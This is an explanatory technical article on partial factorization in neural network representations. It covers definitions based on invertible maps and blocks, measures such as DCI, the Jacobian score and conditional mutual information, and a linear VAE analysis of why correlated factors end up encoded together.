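# Partial factorization in learned representations: why networks encode some input factors together

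## What is partial factorization?

A neural network's representation is partially factorized when it encodes some factors of the input separately and others jointly. For example, given a picture of an object, a network might encode colour in one group of activations, and shape and position together in another. Partial factorization lies between two better-known extremes. In a fully factorized representation, which much of the literature calls "disentangled", each group encodes only one factor. An entangled representation has no such groups.

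Researchers care about the difference mainly because of compositional generalization, meaning correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar elements. A network that has seen green balls and red cubes may or may not process a green cube correctly. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether encoding colour separately from shape helps, though it seems natural that it would.

### Factors, layers and activations

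A *factor* is one of the variables that generate the input and could in principle vary separately. Artificial datasets make the factors explicit. For example, Causal3DIdent is a set of computer-rendered images that von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, above a coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. The factors are the object's class and ten numbers: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, one each for the hues of the object, ground and spotlight, and one for the spotlight's position.

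A neural network receives only the pixels and processes them in steps called *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new one. The new numbers are the layer's *activations*, one for each unit (or neuron), and the whole list is its *representation* of the input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write this computation as h_(l+1) = f_l(h_l), where h_l holds the activations of layer l and f_l is the function that the layer computes. Training adjusts these functions until the final output fits the examples, but it does not guarantee that each factor ends up with its own units.

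Two factors are *correlated* in a dataset when the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. (Statisticians often reserve the word for linear relations and call the general case statistical dependence.) Von Kügelgen and colleagues imitated the camouflage of snowshoe hares by drawing each hare's hue from a range centred on the hues of the ground and the spotlight. Hares that stand out from their surroundings are still possible, but rarer.

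### The definition

Full factorization usually means that each factor has its own dimension, or its own group of neighbouring dimensions, in the representation. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) uses this definition. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) instead defines it in terms of change, so that altering one factor of the observation alters one factor of the representation. Both definitions use the representation's existing coordinates, without transforming them first.

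Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, allow a change of coordinates first. Their reason is easy to see with two units whose activations are x + y and x − y. Neither unit belongs to a single factor, yet half the sum of the two activations is x and half the difference is y. So write a(x, y, z) for the activations of a layer with D units, and let T be an invertible map, one that turns the D activations into D new numbers in such a way that another map can undo the step exactly. The layer is fully factorized if some T gives

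T(a(x, y, z)) = [b_x(x), b_y(y), b_z(z)]

where each b is a *block*, a group of the new coordinates that depends on the factors in its brackets and on nothing else. It is partly factorized if some T gives, for instance,

T(a(x, y, z)) = [b_xy(x, y), b_z(z)]

Here x and y share a block while z has its own. Liang and colleagues expect this to help somewhat, since a network could reuse the xy block in new contexts of z. They also say, but do not test, that the arrangement is common when x and y are correlated in the training data or when the architecture merges them early.

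Liang and colleagues include in their formula the condition that the blocks should show "minimal cross-dependence". Real networks rarely separate anything perfectly, so the formula has to allow some dependence, but they give no threshold for it. We need measurements to determine how much z can influence the xy block before the two no longer count as separate. We can call this remaining influence *residual cross-dependence*.

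The number of coordinates in a block does not determine the number of factors in it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle needs two coordinates, but the day of the week is one factor, so a representation can contain such a block and still be fully factorized.

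### Three factors of ten values each

Suppose x, y and z can each take ten values, which makes a thousand possible inputs. Suppose also that the layer uses a one-hot code, in which every value has its own unit, with activation 1 when the value occurs and 0 otherwise.

With full factorization the layer needs 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 units. If x and y share a block, that block needs 100 units, one for each pair of values, and z adds 10, for a total of 110. If all three factors share one block, the layer needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 units, one per input. The codes also differ in how many inputs each unit responds to. In the 30-unit code, the unit for x = 3 responds to 100 inputs. In the 110-unit code, the unit for the pair x = 3, y = 7 responds to 10, while each unit for z still responds to 100. In the 1,000-unit code, each unit responds to one input.

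These totals are specific to one-hot codes. A layer that stores each factor as a graded number needs only three units. If the values run from 0 to 9, a single unit with activation 100x + 10y + z distinguishes all thousand inputs, so a small layer can mix the factors as thoroughly as a large one.

### Reversible and irreversible mixing

The coordinates x + y and x − y each mix the two factors, but a later step can still separate them. This is *reversible mixing*. If the layer keeps only x + y, the result is *irreversible mixing*, because x = 3, y = 4 and x = 2, y = 5 produce the same activation and no map T can recover which pair occurred.

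Liang and colleagues list operations that can mix factors irreversibly. Pooling condenses several positions or channels into one number. Saturating functions clip their input; ReLU, a common example, turns every negative number into zero. A layer with fewer units than the one before it may force factors to mix. By contrast, normalizing flows, networks whose layers are invertible by design, can shuffle and blend channels without losing information.

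A layer can look scrambled without having lost any information. Whether a given pooling or clipping step loses information depends on the rest of the layer. Clipping one unit loses nothing if another unit carries the same quantity. Going from the 1,000-unit code to the 30-unit code removes 970 dimensions but loses no information, because the thousand inputs stay distinct, and it even separates the factors. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, almost surely keep all their inputs distinct in every layer if their weights are still random and the arithmetic is exact. Real computers round their numbers, so a difference that exists in theory may be too small to use.

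### What the definition lets through

Liang and colleagues require each block to depend on a subset of the factors. Taken literally, this counts every representation as partly factorized. The set of all factors is a subset of itself, so a single block b_xyz(x, y, z) meets the condition when T is the identity. To exclude this case, the definition must also require at least two blocks, at least one of which depends on several factors but not all of them.

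The definition also admits fully factorized representations, because one can always label the pair (b_x, b_y) as b_xy. Theis addressed the same problem in signal processing in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*. He wanted to split a signal into independent groups without fixing their sizes beforehand, and noted that his definition would not enforce any split without a further restriction. He therefore admitted only irreducible groups, which contain no smaller independent part. The same restriction works here. A block b_xy is joint only if no permitted T divides it into a part for x and a part for y.

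The definition still depends on which maps T are allowed. If T can be any invertible map, then on a finite dataset, every representation that gives different inputs different activations counts as fully factorized, provided the layer has at least as many units as there are factors. The dataset is then a finite list of distinct points in space, and an invertible map can carry it to any other list of distinct points of the same length. In particular, it can carry the point for input (x, y, z) to the point whose coordinates are x, y, z and then zeros. Requiring T to be smooth, an example Liang and colleagues mention, does not help, because smooth invertible maps can perform the same rearrangement in two or more dimensions. The 1,000-unit code would therefore be fully factorized, and so would an untrained network with random weights, as long as it keeps its inputs apart. Almost nothing would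 count as partially factorized. Factors that vary continuously need a different argument, but anyone who tests a network does so on a finite sample.

Sutter and colleagues prove a related result about testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The usual test applies an invertible map to the activations, replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, maps everything back, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They show that if the map is unrestricted, any network passes for any algorithm that solves the same task, under conditions they consider mild. There must be countably many possible inputs, no layer may lose information, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. In their experiments, the same problem appeared even outside these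 conditions. On a task in which a language model must name the person who receives something, a flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues call such a map a form of extreme overfitting. But they scored their learned maps on held-out examples, so a routine check for overfitting would not have exposed the problem.

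The obvious remedy is to restrict T, for example to linear maps, which multiply the activations by an invertible matrix. Liang and colleagues also give this linear version before they relax it. It classifies the one-hot codes correctly, which we can check by counting dimensions. Functions of a single ten-valued factor span ten dimensions. Blocks for x, y and z together span at most 28, because all three include the constant functions, which count only once. Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the number of dimensions that the activations span. The 1,000-unit code spans 1,000, so no such matrix can bring it into the form [b_x, b_y, b_z]. The form [b_xy, b_z] can span at most 100 + 10 − 1 = 109 dimensions. The 110-unit code spans exactly 109, which is consistent with this form and too many for full factorization.

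The linear test does not forbid reading x off the 1,000-unit code with a simple sum, by adding up the hundred units that share each value of x. Reading a factor out of a layer is much easier than factorizing the layer, because factorization constrains every coordinate. The linear version of the test from Liang and colleagues also allows the code to be projected to fewer dimensions before the test. If the analyst can use knowledge of the factors to choose that projection, the loophole reopens, because the same sums reduce the 1,000-unit code to a perfectly factorized 30-unit code.

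A linear test will fail a network that keeps two factors apart along curved surfaces, and it will count reversible mixing by a nonlinear layer as entanglement even though no information is lost. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to balance the complexity of the map against its accuracy. So a claim that a layer is partly factorized is incomplete without the class of maps allowed for T. For example, a layer with activations x + y, x − y and z is partly factorized if T may only reorder the units, and fully factorized if T may be any invertible matrix.

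### Functional and statistical dependence

A block depends *functionally* on a factor if changing that factor while holding the others fixed changes the block. Two blocks depend on each other *statistically* if, across the dataset, the value of one helps predict the value of the other. The formula b_xy(x, y) describes functional dependence. Liang and colleagues also write that blocks should be "independent of other blocks", which a statistician would read as statistical independence. Blocks can be independent in either sense without being independent in the other.

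Blocks of a representation can be cleanly separated and still be correlated. Suppose a network is given pictures of camouflaged hares, and one block encodes the hare's hue while another encodes the hue of the ground. Changing only the hare's hue changes only the first block, but the two blocks are correlated across the pictures because the hues are. Blocks can also be statistically independent without being separated. Let x and y be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let one block encode x and the other the product xy. Knowing x doesn't help predict xy, but flipping x while y stays fixed changes both blocks.

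An experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows how easily the two get confused. They generated data from five "content" variables and five "style" variables, then trained an encoder with five outputs on pairs of observations that shared their content but could differ in style. In theory, the outputs should then hold only the content. They predicted both kinds of variable from the outputs and recorded R², the share of the variation that the prediction captures. When all variables were independent, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.06 for style. When style depended on content, R² was 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style. Much of this rise for style would be expected even if the outputs held only the content, because content that shapes style also helps predict it.

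In a third condition, the variables were correlated within content and within style, but style did not depend on content, and R² for style was still 0.37. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that correlated content variables take up fewer than five effective dimensions, and that the encoder used the spare capacity to store some style, which is functional leakage. The run that gave 0.80 had the same internal correlations, so part of that figure may also be leakage, but R² alone is not enough to determine how much.

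If x and y always take the same value in a dataset, every function of x is also a function of y on that dataset. Telling which of the two a block depends on then requires inputs from outside the dataset.

### Older accounts of multi-factor blocks

The idea of a block that holds several variables is older than the phrase "partial factorization", and different versions of the idea define a block differently.

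Independent subspace analysis extends independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from recordings of their mixture, such as single voices at a cocktail party. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* illustrates the extension with a party where people talk in groups. Speakers within a group depend on one another, while the groups are independent. Theis defined the task as finding an invertible matrix that turns the data into statistically independent, irreducible blocks. He showed that the solution is unique, apart from the order of equally large blocks and invertible linear changes inside each block, if the data have a finite covariance and no independent part follows a Gaussian distribution. (Rotating two independent Gaussians of equal spread gives two independent Gaussians again, so the original axes cannot be identified.)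 *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* also treats irreducibility as the key condition. Theis then mixed one two-dimensional source with one single source and ran three standard algorithms, which look for single independent components rather than blocks, a hundred times. None recovered the original mixing matrix, though two of the three found the right blocks. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the idea to nonlinear mixtures in which some sources stand alone and others come in groups.

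This definition is based on statistical dependence and does not mention factors. Suppose that a layer has separate units for x, y and z, and that x and y are correlated in the data. Independent subspace analysis of the activations will generally put the units for x and y into one block. This grouping correctly reflects the correlation in the dataset, but it wrongly suggests that the network encodes x and y together.

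Von Kügelgen and colleagues define *block-identifiability* using a function. An encoder block-identifies the content if its content outputs equal h(c), where c stands for the true content variables and h is some invertible function. The outputs then contain all the information about content and none that comes from style alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that, unlike independent subspace analysis, this definition allows the blocks to be statistically dependent. It also avoids the problem with an unrestricted T, because h acts only inside the content block. It can mix the content variables with each other in any invertible way, but it cannot remove style from a block that contains some.

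In the simplest case of the model that Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022) present in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, the true factors z and the learned factors ẑ satisfy z = Lẑ + b, where L is an invertible matrix and b is a constant vector. Disentanglement is complete when L only reorders and rescales the factors. It is partial when L also mixes factors but has at least one zero entry. With ten factors, L has a hundred entries and a single zero is enough, so, as they note, the label covers everything from almost total entanglement to almost none. Their theorem is more informative because it predicts where the zeros will be. In a setting with observed actions and no influence of the past on the present, the true factor z_i does not depend on the learned factor ẑ_j whenever some action affects z_i but not z_j. If every action that shifts an object changes both of its position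 coordinates, those two may stay mixed with each other, while the object as a whole separates from objects that other actions move. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the approach to nonparametric models.

Partial disentanglement in the sense of Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien differs from the partial factorization of Liang and colleagues. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien judge the axes that training happens to produce, whereas Liang and colleagues ask whether better axes exist. In this simplest case, L is invertible, so multiplying the learned factors by L restores every true factor to its own coordinate. A partly disentangled representation is therefore fully factorized here if T may be any invertible matrix.

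## How can partial factorization be measured?

To measure partial factorization, researchers need test inputs whose factor values they know, so that they can check how the activations vary with those values. The available measures often disagree. For example, a layer with activations x + y and x − y gets the best possible score on one measure below and the worst on another, because the first compares directions in activation space and the second scores units individually.

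### Single-factor effects and interactions

Let h(x, y) be the activation of one unit, and suppose that x and y vary independently across the test inputs. We can split the activation into

h(x, y) = m + e_x(x) + e_y(y) + i(x, y)

Here m is the mean activation, e_x(x) is the average activation at a given value of x, minus m, and e_y(y) is the same for y. The *interaction* i(x, y) is what remains of h after subtracting these three terms. Because the factors are independent, the variances of e_x, e_y and i add up to the variance of h.

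For example, let x and y each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let h(0,0) = 0, h(1,0) = 1, h(0,1) = 1 and h(1,1) = 3. The mean is 1.25. The unit averages 0.5 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, so e_x is −0.75 or +0.75, and e_y takes the same values. Adding the effects to the mean predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75. The interaction is the difference between the true activations and these predictions, which is +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.25. Its variance is 0.0625, while each single-factor effect has a variance of 0.5625. The interaction therefore accounts for about 5% of the total variance of 1.1875.

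The unit can have a small interaction and still encode both factors. If it is meant to encode x alone, everything that involves y counts as residual cross-dependence, which comes to 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, or 53% of the variance. A unit with activation x + y responds to both factors with no interaction at all.

The interaction also depends on the scale of the activations. If a later step turns 3 into 2 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, the interaction disappears. But the unit still carries the same information, and its value is still the same for (1,0) and (0,1).

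With three factors, the split has three single-factor effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. This gives a direct test of partial factorization when T must be linear. If a linear T transforms a layer into the form [b_xy(x, y), b_z(z)], every unit is a weighted sum of functions of x and y together and functions of z alone. The xz, yz and xyz interactions must therefore be zero in every unit, while the xy interaction can have any size. The test can rule this form out but can't establish it, because a layer that keeps only x + y + z also has no interactions, even though no map can separate its factors.

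*Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (2015) applies the same split to whole layers of image networks. It reports how much of a layer's variance each factor explains and how much is left over, and treats a small remainder as a sign that the layer largely separates the factors. That conclusion is too strong, because a small remainder shows only that the effects of the factors add together, and they may do so along the same direction.

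### Directions in the space of activations

Liang and colleagues propose a score that does compare directions. It applies to two continuous factors and uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes that describes how fast each unit changes as each factor changes. Let g_xx be the sum over all units of the squared slope for x, g_yy the same for y, and g_xy the sum of the products of the two slopes. The score at a given input is

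1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

and averaging it over a grid of inputs gives a score for the layer. The table works it out for four small layers. It also gives √(g_xx g_yy − g_xy²), which measures how much the layer stretches or shrinks a small patch of (x, y) values, and the angle between the direction in which x moves the activations and the direction in which y does.

| Activations | g_xx | g_yy | g_xy | Score | Stretch | Angle |
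|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y, x − y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 90° |
| x, x + y | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 45° |
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0° |
| 10x + y | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0° |

In the first layer, both units mix the factors, but the score is 1 because the two directions are perpendicular. The second layer scores only 0.67, although a linear map can separate the factors completely, since subtracting its first unit from its second gives y. The third layer has lost the information needed to tell x from y, and it scores 0.5. This is the lowest possible score because |g_xy| cannot exceed half of g_xx + g_yy, so the second layer's 0.67 is only about a third of the way up the scale.

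The last layer's score is the most misleading. The layer mixes x and y irreversibly, just as the third does, but it scores 0.90 because its slope for x is much larger than its slope for y. The stretch detects this mixing because it falls to zero whenever the two directions coincide. Liang and colleagues also compute the stretch, to show where a network warps its input space.

The Jacobian score also misses interactions. Suppose the factors are a radius r and an angle θ, and the activations are r cos θ and r sin θ. Each unit multiplies a function of one factor by a function of the other, and no linear map separates the two factors. But the directions in which the activations move as r and θ change are perpendicular at every point, so the score is always 1.

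For three or more factors, Liang and colleagues suggest inspecting the individual entries of g and offer no single score. If z has its own block, perpendicular to the block for x and y, then g_xz and g_yz are zero and g_xy can take any value.

Some factors move the activations along several directions, as the days of the week do when they form a circle. We then need to compare subspaces. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) does this for two quantities, N and P, in AlexNet and other image networks. It averages the responses at each of 30 levels of N, whatever the value of P, and finds the one or two directions along which these averages vary most. It does the same for seven ranges of P. If the columns of V_N and V_P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the smallest angle between them is

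θ = arccos σ_max(V_Nᵀ V_P)

where σ_max is the largest singular value of the matrix. An angle of 90° means that every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 0° means that they share a direction. (Another way to find the subspaces is to vary one factor at a time, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) does.)

Averaging over P removes the interaction, so this angle can't detect it. The angle also doesn't measure how strongly each factor changes the activations. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) uses a related measure that is highest when the factors' directions are perpendicular. It notes that the angle hardly matters if one factor has almost no effect on the activations.

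### The kernel measure

Liang and colleagues also propose a measure based on similarities between inputs. A *kernel* K assigns a number to each pair of inputs, for example the dot product of their activations. They write it as a weighted sum, K = Σ θ_ℓ K_ℓ, in which each term K_ℓ depends on a subset of the factors. The analyst chooses a set S of low-order terms, such as those that involve only one factor, and computes the share of the weight that they carry:

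Σ_(ℓ in S) w(θ_ℓ) / Σ_ℓ w(θ_ℓ)

The weight w can be the absolute value of θ_ℓ or its square.

The three one-hot codes with ten values per factor illustrate this. Let δ_x be 1 if two inputs have the same value of x and 0 otherwise, and define δ_y and δ_z in the same way. The dot product is then δ_x + δ_y + δ_z for the 30-unit code, δ_x δ_y + δ_z for the 110-unit code, and δ_x δ_y δ_z for the 1,000-unit code. Single-factor terms carry all the weight in the first code, half in the second and none in the third. If S also includes the pairwise terms, the shares become 1, 1 and 0, so only the 110-unit code's share rises. The analyst has to add the pairs one at a time to find out which pair has merged.

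However, the same kernel can have several expansions. If all values are equally common, δ_x averages 1/10, and we can write it as 1/10 + c_x, where c_x averages zero. Multiplying out δ_x δ_y δ_z in this form produces small single-factor and pairwise terms. Excluding the constant, these terms make up 25% of the absolute weight, compared with zero before, although the layer hasn't changed. Shares are therefore comparable only if they come from the same expansion. They also depend on the sampled inputs, and Liang and colleagues warn that a sparse sample can miss interactions between factors.

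Liang and colleagues' other kernel measure counts the fewest terms needed to write the kernel when each term is a product of one kernel per factor. They call a kernel that needs only one such term "purely factorized". This count puts the one-hot codes in the wrong order, since the 1,000-unit code needs one term and the 30-unit code needs three. When they introduce the weight share, they also describe a kernel with a single term for all factors as pure memorization. The weight share fits the definition of factorization better than the count does.

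### DCI and the merged pair

The best-known measure of disentanglement is DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced it. They train a *probe* for each factor, a small model that predicts the factor from the activations, and record the importance R_ij of unit i in predicting factor j. Dividing each unit's importances by their sum gives proportions P_ij. With K factors, the unit's disentanglement score is

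D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

A unit's disentanglement score, D_i, is 1 if the unit helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The overall score is an average of the D_i, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance, so that unused units don't count. Completeness is calculated the same way for each factor instead of each unit, and is 1 if only one unit helps to predict that factor. Informativeness is the error of the probe's predictions.

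The scores depend on the type of probe. Eastwood and Williams tested several networks on images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. With a sparse linear probe, InfoGAN scored 0.75 for disentanglement and β-VAE scored 0.66. With random forests, which average many decision trees, the scores were 0.91 and 0.90. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses a third type, gradient-boosted trees.

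DCI's disentanglement score also depends on the coordinates. The layer with activations x + y and x − y scores 0, although rotating it would give each factor its own unit. The score is inflated when a layer has many more units than factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) constructed codes that mix all factors linearly. These codes scored about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor and about 0.80 with ten, though they were just as mixed.

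The entropy in D_i (the logarithmic sum) causes another problem for measuring partial factorization, because it can give a unit that fully merges two factors a higher score than one that mostly encodes a single factor. Suppose there are ten factors. A unit that draws equally on two of them scores 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.70, while a unit that draws 73% of its importance from one factor and 3% from each of the others scores only 0.49. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the entropy on similar grounds. It argues that a unit should score high if it reflects one factor well and all others equally poorly, and gives a case in which DCI is only 0.6.

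Averaging can then almost completely hide the merged pair. For example, if eight of ten equally important units encode one factor each, and the other two both draw equally on the remaining two factors, the overall score is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.70) / 10 = 0.94, which looks like nearly perfect disentanglement. If we compute the score for the merged pair alone, it is 0.

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, on images in which two factors were correlated. Standard scores over all factors showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, which they attribute partly to averaging over all factors. When they recomputed the scores on the correlated pair alone, DCI tracked the merging of the two factors, but the other scores showed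 a weak trend or none.

They therefore also used a *pairwise entanglement score*, based on a procedure from *A Sober Look*. It starts from the importances, as in this made-up example:

| | Size | Viewing angle | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |

One way to score a pair of factors is to connect a unit to a factor wherever the importance reaches a threshold, then lower the threshold step by step. The pair's score is the threshold at which the two factors first become connected. Size and viewing angle connect through unit 1 at 0.40, while size and colour connect through unit 3 at only 0.05. Unlike an average, the score shows which pair is merged.

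This score also has a flaw, because it counts indirect connections between factors. In the example, viewing angle and colour get a score of 0.05 through size, though no unit depends on both. If one unit merged x with y and another merged y with z, x and z would also get a high score. Träuble and colleagues compare the correlated pair's score with the median score of the other pairs, which is a sensible precaution because even independent factors score above zero in practice.

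### Correlated test data

Probes can also mislead when the factors are correlated in the test data. Suppose x and y both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and a unit encodes only x. The best linear prediction of y from this unit is 0.9x, which explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance of y. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the unit encodes y, even though changing y while x stays fixed would not affect the unit.

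Joshi and colleagues show that a metric can score a code too high or too low. They tested the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor with one unit and averages the correlations. For a code that mixes the factors linearly, MCC rose as high as 0.97 as the factors became more correlated, close to the score of a perfectly separated code. This happens because a mixed unit correlates more strongly with each factor when the factors are correlated. A unit with activation x + y has a correlation of 0.71 with x if x and y are independent, but 0.97 if their correlation is 0.9. DCI's disentanglement score was too low, falling close to zero for codes that were mixed but had lost no information.

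One remedy is to ask what a unit reveals about y once x is already known. The *conditional mutual information* I(h; y | x) measures this. It is zero for the unit that encodes only x, however strongly x and y are correlated. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, build a score called CInfoM on this idea. For unit h_i and factor s_j, they compute

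C_ij = I(h_i; s_j | all other factors) / H(s_j | all other factors)

where the entropy H is the uncertainty about s_j that remains when the other factors are known. For each unit, they divide the largest C_ij by the sum of all its C_ij, and then average over units to get A. With K factors,

CInfoM = (A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This score is 1 if each unit is informative about only one factor, and 0 if each is equally informative about all of them. When the network reads the factors out linearly, Dorrell and colleagues use a version that counts only information a linear readout could extract.

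Conditioning also detects some mixing that ordinary mutual information misses. For example, the product xy of two independent ±1 factors gives no information about either factor alone, but it determines x once y is known.

CInfoM still averages over units, so it too can hide a merged pair. The ten-unit example above would score 0.89. The individual C_ij are more informative. Conditioning also works for whole blocks. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) requires that a variable encoding one factor carry no further information about the others once that factor is known. For a block b_xy, the corresponding requirement is I(b_xy; z | x, y) = 0.

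The conditional measures only work if the analyst has measured all the relevant factors. Dorrell and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated. Each unit encodes one object, but if an analyst knows about only two of the objects, the units for the third appear to encode a mixture of those two. Strong correlations are also a problem. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance of y remains once x is known, and the estimate uses only that remainder. If x determines y completely, the denominator of C_ij is zero and the score is undefined.

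The other remedy is to test on data in which the factors vary independently. The unit that encodes only x then explains none of the variance of y. Such data is easy to produce with rendered images but often impossible to obtain with photographs. Giving more weight to rare combinations can help, but not if some combinations never occur. Independent test data may also contain combinations that the network never saw in training, and the network may encode these differently from familiar ones. This remedy also doesn't fix the averaging problem. Träuble and colleagues also computed their overall scores on uncorrelated data and still found no clear trend.

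### Which measure answers which question?

The full table of importances and the pairwise entanglement score are better than an overall average for finding out whether single units mix factors. If the test data are correlated, the C_ij are safer. All of these measures depend on the choice of coordinates, so they can't show whether a simple rotation would separate the factors.

Measuring partial factorization requires both the interactions between factors and the angles between their subspaces. Suppose the factors vary independently and we want to show that a layer has the form [b_xy, b_z] under a linear map. All interactions that involve z must be close to zero, and the joint subspace for x and y must not share a direction with the subspace for z. Any angle above 0° between these subspaces is enough in principle, though noise makes small angles hard to use. To show that x and y share a block,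 we also need either an xy interaction or a direction common to the subspaces for x and y. Otherwise, a linear map could split the block further.

Whether mixed factors can be recovered depends on what information the representation retains, and measuring that information requires a capable enough probe. *DCI-ES* (2022) points out that a measure of informativeness is accurate only if the probe can extract everything the representation contains about a factor. In the teapot experiment, the prediction error for a standard variational autoencoder was 0.37 with the linear probe and 0.09 with random forests, so the representation did contain most of the information that the linear probe missed.

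Some scores are high by chance when there are many units and few samples. Joshi and colleagues found an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many units as samples, and they recommend reporting a random code's score for comparison. R² on held-out data stayed near zero in the same test. So if a flexible probe accurately predicts both x and y on held-out inputs where the two vary independently, the layer has kept them distinguishable. If the probe fails, a better one might still succeed. Two inputs that differ in x but produce identical activations are stronger evidence that the layer has lost information about x, because no probe can distinguish them.

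## Why are correlated factors encoded together?

When two factors are correlated, most of their joint variation lies along a single direction. A network that compresses its input can store only that direction and lose little information. Liang and colleagues expected correlated factors to share a block but did not test this. A linear example shows how this sharing can arise and when it destroys information.

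### Two factors with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose x and y each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Rotating the axes by 45° gives two new coordinates, (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The sum coordinate has variance 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the difference coordinate has variance 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the new axes are the *principal axes* of the data.

Suppose two factors, x and y, each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If a network has room for only one number, the best one to keep is the sum, x + y. Each factor can then be estimated as half the sum. The error for x is (x − y)/2, which has a variance of 0.05, and the error for y has the same variance, so the sum explains 95% of the variance of each factor. Keeping only x would explain all of the variance of x but just 81% of the variance of y, an average of 90.5%.

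Keeping both coordinates mixes the factors reversibly, whereas keeping only the sum mixes them irreversibly.

### What a variational autoencoder keeps

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an input into a few numbers called *latents*, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from them. For each latent, the encoder computes the mean and variance of a distribution, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for latents whose distribution departs from a fixed *prior*, usually independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. A weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The decoder also has a variance η², which sets how much reconstruction error counts as noise.

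In a linear VAE, we can work out the loss separately for each principal axis. Take an axis along which the data have variance λ. The encoder multiplies the coordinate by w and adds noise of variance s², and the decoder multiplies the result by v. The loss for this axis is

(1/2η²) [λ(1 − vw)² + v²s²] + (β/2) [λw² + s² − 1 − ln s²]

The first bracket is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. For a given v, the best encoder has w = v/(v² + βη²) and s² = βη²/(v² + βη²). Substituting these values leaves, apart from a constant,

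(β/2) [λ/t + ln t], where t = v² + βη²

This expression falls until t = λ and rises afterwards, but t cannot be smaller than βη². If λ is greater than βη², the minimum lies at v² = λ − βη², and the VAE keeps the axis. Otherwise the minimum lies at v = 0, and the VAE drops the axis. Wang and Ziyin (2022) prove the general version of this threshold in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*.

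In the example, the VAE therefore keeps both the sum and the difference if βη² is below 0.1, only the sum if βη² is at least 0.1 but below 1.9, and neither if it is 1.9 or higher. For any positive correlation ρ, it drops the difference once βη² reaches 1 − ρ, so a stronger correlation lowers the βη² at which this information is lost. The table gives the share of each latent's variance that carries information about the input, 1 − βη²/λ, with the remainder being noise.

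| βη² | Sum | Difference | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | Reversible |
| 0.05 | 97% | 50% | Reversible from the encoder's means |
| 0.2 | 89% | Dropped | Irreversible |
| 2 | Dropped | Dropped | Nothing left to mix |

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that each latent in an optimal linear VAE follows one principal axis of the data, provided that the axes have different variances. This happens because the encoder adds noise to each latent independently. An ordinary linear autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct the data equally well from x and y, their sum and difference, or any other invertible mixture. If x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every rotation is equally good for the VAE too. If they have equal variance and are correlated at all, the sum and difference are the best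 choice.

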